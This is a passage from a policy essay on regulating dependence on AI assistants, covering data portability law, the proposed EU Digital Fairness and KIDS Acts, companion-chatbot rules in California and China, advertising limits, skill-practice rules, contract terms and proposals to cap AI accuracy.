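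| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(9) | Very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" | Data the user provided or generated, with continuous access | Binds the first gatekeepers since March 2024 |
| Data Act, rules on switching | Providers of cloud computing and online software | The customer's inputs and outputs, but not the provider's trade secrets | Applies since September 2025; switching fees end in January 2027 |

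None of these laws mentions an assistant's memory of its user, so whether the user can take it to a rival depends on what it contains. European privacy regulators said in 2017 that "provided" data includes what a service records while someone uses it, such as a search history, but not what the company infers from it. If our office worker once told the assistant that the monthly report goes to the finance director, they can take that message with them. If the assistant inferred from fifty chats that they like short tables and get anxious before deadlines, they probably can't take that note, although it may be more useful. The worker could ask to see it under a separate right of access, but the company wouldn't have to supply it in a form that a rival could import.

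The Digital Markets Act would do more, because continuous access to data could let someone keep two assistants up to date at once. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but only after the Commission designates the company, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the seven companies it had designated by mid-2024.

For firms that buy AI assistants, the Data Act matters most. It plausibly covers assistants sold as online services, and it lets customers start switching providers with at most two months' notice. But it doesn't clearly forbid penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so it may do little about multiyear minimum-spend deals.

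Exported data used to be nearly useless to ordinary people, who got gigabytes of files they couldn't read. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents can now read such files whatever their format. They had 15 people download their own records from several services. An agent then tried to predict each person's Amazon purchases over the next three months by choosing from a list that included 40 decoys. At least one real purchase appeared in its top five choices 86.6% of the time with Amazon's records alone, and 90% with Google's added.

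That gain is small, and nobody in the experiment moved an assistant's memory. Still, the result suggests that the file format is becoming less of an obstacle than the company's willingness to hand over the data. Wang and colleagues warn that platforms have both the incentive and the resources to do the minimum. Voluntary import tools like Claude's partly avoid this problem by asking the old assistant for the data directly.

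### What happened when people could keep their phone numbers

Since November 2003, American mobile customers have been able to keep their numbers when they change carriers. Minjung Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that within seven months average prices had fallen by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 4.8% for medium plans and 6.8% for the largest. If AI assistants followed the same pattern, people with years of stored history and large bills would benefit most.

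Brian Viard (2007) found that AT&T charged less for toll-free service after American businesses could take their numbers to a rival. This supports Farrell and Klemperer's view that switching costs usually raise the average price.

The details of the rule seem to matter a lot. Sean Lyons (2006) compared countries and found that phone number portability lowered prices and increased switching where a number moved within five days, but not where it took longer. A right to download an assistant's memory might therefore achieve very little if the download arrives a month later. The memory may also work less well after a move than a phone number, which works equally well on every network.

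Portability rules wouldn't reduce dependence on AI in general. The freelancer in the earlier example could pay a rival $20 a month, and switching costs of $15 let the first seller charge $35. If a portability rule cut those costs to $5, the price would fall to $25. The freelancer would save $10 a month, but working alone would still leave them only $20 ahead, down from $70 before their skill faded. If every seller then doubled its price, being able to switch wouldn't protect the freelancer. The lower price of $25 would also give them less reason to practice.

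### Europe's proposed rules on design

The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the proposed Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. The Act is not yet law, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) stresses. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

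Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the company's business model. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. At OpenAI's recent revenue of about $10 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion, enough to outweigh the profit from most design tricks.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision," a term that consumer law mostly applies to purchases. A companion app that keeps people talking by making them feel guilty for saying goodbye might therefore break the rules, even if staying costs them no money.

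Users would be able to turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A draft that reporters saw just before publication also covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong conversations, according to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026).

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. That seems right about off switches, which help people who already know which feature keeps them using a product. A company that profits from the feature has no reason to make the switch easy to find. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative and addictive design to business models built on engagement. If they are right, a company that loses one feature will look for another. The proposal partly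 addresses this by letting the Commission add to the list of banned patterns without new legislation.

The ban might also cover some of the AI buttons that Beignon and colleagues collected. The researchers matched many of these buttons to known types of deceptive design, such as repeatedly interrupting users with the same suggestion. But a regulator would have to show that a button was likely to manipulate people, which may be difficult for the buttons that are just large.

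The proposal protects consumers, so it wouldn't cover the business contracts that supply much of the industry's revenue. It also wouldn't restrict an assistant that writes the formula the worker asked for, even if the worker never learns to write one, because the assistant hasn't deceived or manipulated anyone.

A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 17, 2026, explicitly addresses dependence. AI companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The duty would also cover general chatbots. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

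Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may take months to appear. The provider could give a feature to a random half of consenting adult users, withdraw it after three months, and compare how both halves cope. But the results would be weak evidence of how a 13-year-old would react, and running the same trial on children would expose them to the harm the law is meant to prevent.

### California and China on companion chatbots

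California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators also need a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

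An early version of the bill addressed the incentive more directly. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The remaining rules let a company aim for longer sessions as long as it interrupts them. The law also exempts chatbots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

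China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules published in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would bar providers from making addiction, dependence or the replacement of users' social lives a design goal. Providers would have to assess how dependent their users were and intervene when someone showed signs of addiction. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would suggest a pause. Emotional companions would have to let people leave when they asked to, which would rule out the pleading that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

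A ban on making dependence a goal applies only to companies that intend it. The duty to assess users is potentially stronger because it also covers unintended dependence. Its serious drawback is that a company has to monitor its users' emotions to find out who is becoming dependent, and the same records would show which users were least likely to leave if it raised the price.

None of these rules would help the office worker, who has no emotional tie to the assistant and finishes with it in ten seconds.

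### Why a moderate limit on ads can beat a ban

A ban on ads would remove one reason to keep free users coming back, but also the money that pays for their answers. Ji and colleagues used their model of a monopolist to compare a ban with a limit on how intensively the platform can advertise. In their main example, a full load of ads reduces an answer's usefulness by 90%. The table shows consumers' total gain after paying for their plans, with the result for unlimited ads set to 100.

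| Limit on ad intensity | Total gain to consumers |
|---|---|
| No limit | 100 |
| 78% of the maximum | 155 |
| Complete ban | 132 |

At 78% of the maximum, ads reduce an answer's usefulness by about 70% instead of 90%, so the same answer is three times as useful to the reader. The cheap plans get better even though the platform spends somewhat less on them. That makes them more tempting to people on expensive plans, so the platform has to offer those people a better deal to keep them.

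Below that level, a stricter limit starts to hurt consumers. Ad revenue had made it worthwhile to serve people who would pay little for good answers, and as it shrinks, the platform gives them worse answers. Consumers' total gain falls until most people in the lower half receive nothing useful. From that point, a complete ban is an improvement, because there is little ad-funded service left to lose and the middle plans get better without ads.

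The best limit depends heavily on how much damage ads do and how much improving the answers adds to ad revenue. If both are lower, some people get no useful service even with unlimited advertising, and tightening the limit slightly makes consumers worse off. A regulator would have to know which case applied, and the platform is the only company that could easily measure it. A limit also can't raise the platform's profit, and Ji and colleagues find that consumers gain more than the platform loses only under a narrow set of conditions.

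Cheaper computing might have some of the same effect. In the model, lower computing costs never lead the platform to show anyone more ads, and people on partly ad-supported plans see fewer. Total ad revenue can still grow because the remaining ads appear beside better answers.

This model doesn't include user skill. A limit on ads would weaken the motive to compete for free users' time, but not the motive to keep subscribers who can't manage without the product.

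US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about advertising in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act. Ji and colleagues report that the bill would ban chatbot advertising to minors. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a supporter will have to reintroduce it. OpenAI launched its ads for adults only, so the bill might change little there, but it would legally require a policy that the company can now drop.

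The Digital Fairness Act is narrower on this point. It would stop companies from using profiles to target ads at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, but would not oblige them to collect extra data to find out. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission had favored a wider ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but that the proposal's article on advertising leaves this ban out. When someone tells an assistant about their debts or divorce, it has more information about their vulnerabilities than most advertisers have had.

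### Keeping pilots and doctors in practice

Aviation has the most developed rules on practicing skills. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged American airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and in 2022 it published longer guidance that also covers monitoring the flight path. Both are advisory, but a binding FAA rule requires airline pilots to train in a simulator for situations such as unreliable airspeed readings and arrivals flown by hand.

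Advice is hard to enforce when nobody measures whether people follow it. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. More hand-flying would also do little to reduce the navigation errors that Casner and colleagues found.

These rules apply to airlines and pilots, not to the companies that make autopilots. They can still influence what manufacturers sell, because an airline that has to keep its pilots in practice needs equipment that pilots can partly switch off. If accounting firms or hospitals had a similar duty, AI companies would have customers willing to pay for an assistant that sometimes leaves work to their staff.

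Proposals for medicine have focused on trainees. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, Raja-Elie Abdulnour and colleagues suggested that when trainees have used AI, supervisors question them about their diagnosis and the evidence for it. This takes a few minutes and requires no change to the software, but it depends on supervisors who learned to diagnose without AI.

A hospital could check whether experienced doctors are losing skill by comparing the colonoscopies they do without the AI tool from year to year. It would need about 840 unaided examinations in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in the Polish study. Few doctors do that many, so hospitals would have to pool doctors' results and couldn't tell which doctor had lost skill. Each of those patients would also go without a tool that might have found a growth the doctor missed.

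The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organizations using high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to check later whether those people are still competent.

### What buyers could put in a contract

Large buyers can act without waiting for legislation. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI, including through contract terms on moving data and models to another supplier. It would also be useful for each agency to run one real service on a rival's model for a week every year, since switching may not work if nobody has tried it. Neither measure would show whether the agency's staff could do the work without AI.

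In January 2026, England's Department for Education added a section on pupils' cognitive development to its product standards for generative AI in schools. A school could go further by requiring in its contract that hints come before answers and that only a teacher can change this. Students can leave the learning modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and such a contract would prevent that, at least on the school's accounts. They could still use an ordinary chatbot at home.

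Employers might start by changing the minimum-spend clause in their contracts. Suppose a firm has promised to spend $100,000 a month on an assistant and uses all of it. If staff work without AI one day in 20 to stay in practice, the firm still pays about $5,000 for service it doesn't use. A clause that lowered the minimum to account for practice days would remove that penalty. The seller would lose some revenue, so a buyer would probably have to ask for the clause while negotiating something the seller wants, such as a longer contract.

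An employer could also ask the seller to report how often each team repeats the same kind of request. If the sales team has asked for the same formula every month for two years, a manager can decide whether a lesson is worth an hour of the team's time. The report should give only team totals, or employees will reasonably see it as surveillance and take their questions to personal accounts.

Unlike most of the laws, these terms change what a seller earns from each kind of design. But a firm that doesn't mind its staff losing the skill won't ask for them.

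### Making AI less accurate on purpose

The most radical proposal, from Acemoglu and colleagues, is to "garble" the advice that AI gives all users about their own situation. Less accurate advice would leave people a reason to study, so shared knowledge would survive. According to the MIT Stone Center, a temporary moratorium on this kind of AI would last until knowledge had recovered past its tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy.

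The model can illustrate the downside of a cap. In the model, the probability that someone whose information has precision *τ* gets a question right is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within √*τ* of zero. This is about 95% for a precision of 4 and 68% for a precision of 1. Suppose a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both the general facts and their own situation. Suppose also that a cap lowers the precision of their information about their own situation from 4 to 1, and that without a cap the precision of general knowledge would eventually fall from 4 to 0.25.

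| | Right about general facts | Right about own situation | Decisions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, before knowledge erodes | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Capped AI | 95% | 68% | 65% |
| Accurate AI, after knowledge erodes | 38% | 95% | 37% |

In this example, the cap spoils 26 of every 100 decisions from the first day to avoid a larger loss later. If the erosion came all at once, it would have to come within about 15 years for the cap to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 5% a year. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by their long-run outcome for society, so their welfare results leave out the people who get worse advice in the meantime, some of whom would die if the decisions were about cancer treatment.

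The case for capping AI accuracy is stronger when AI is already very accurate. Raising precision from 4 to 9 lifts the chance of being right from 95% to 99.7%, so a small cut at that level reduces accuracy only slightly. Whether knowledge collapses at all depends on how sharply people stop studying when AI improves, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect the answer to differ between fields, because licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers learning no matter what AI can do.

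They also doubt that shared knowledge is shrinking as fast as it seems. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working things out, or they may be doing it in private chats that researchers can't see. AI can also add to general knowledge, as the protein-structure program AlphaFold has done.

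A cap would be very hard to enforce. No company gains by making its product worse, and Kallel and El Louadi think a cap would require an international agreement on accuracy, which is hard to define. Users could also download an open-weight model that ignored the cap. Lighter measures, such as rules for a single profession or usage warnings like those on medicines, would avoid some of these problems.

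A better remedy in the original model is to pool what people learn, for example through public forums and open repositories. In the model, pooling always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, and nobody has to receive bad advice. A government could fund this now. It would preserve what a community knows, but individuals might still lose skills, such as an accountant's ability to write a formula.

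### Objections to regulating dependence

Many of these rules replace people's own view of what is good for them with a regulator's. An adult who would rather have a formula than a lesson has made a reasonable choice, and a law that forced the lesson on them would repeatedly waste their time. This objection is weaker against rules that only make it easier to act on an existing preference, such as requiring a lasting setting that gives hints first. It is also weaker when people can't solve the problem individually. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, all users would benefit from a limit on use, but none gains by setting one alone. Both arguments for regulation apply mostly to free services that compete for users' time, and neither justifies limiting what a paying professional can ask for.

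Rules against dependence could also hurt people who have good reason to depend on an assistant. Someone with severe dyslexia may need one to write a letter to their landlord, and making them attempt the letter first would delay help they need because of a disability. An exemption would help, but they might have to disclose their disability to a software company to get it. Strict limits at work could hurt beginners most, including those learning from the AI's suggestions, since the least experienced support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study gained the most from AI.

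Large companies can also afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a start-up earning $20 million and about 0.005% for OpenAI. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found something similar after the GDPR took effect. In the first week, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%, and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. In the earlier example, a rival stopped the seller from profiting when a user's skill faded, so a design rule that drove out small competitors could let the remaining companies regain some of that profit.

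Some of the practices may already be illegal. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes an argument that existing EU laws partly cover many of them, in which case enforcing those laws would be quicker than writing another. Part of the Commission's answer is that it can directly enforce only rules that apply without national legislation, which is a large part of why it wants to replace the old consumer directive with a regulation. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies from the costlier duties, as the Digital Markets Act does by binding only gatekeepers. The rules might then not apply at all to a companion app with a few thousand lonely users.
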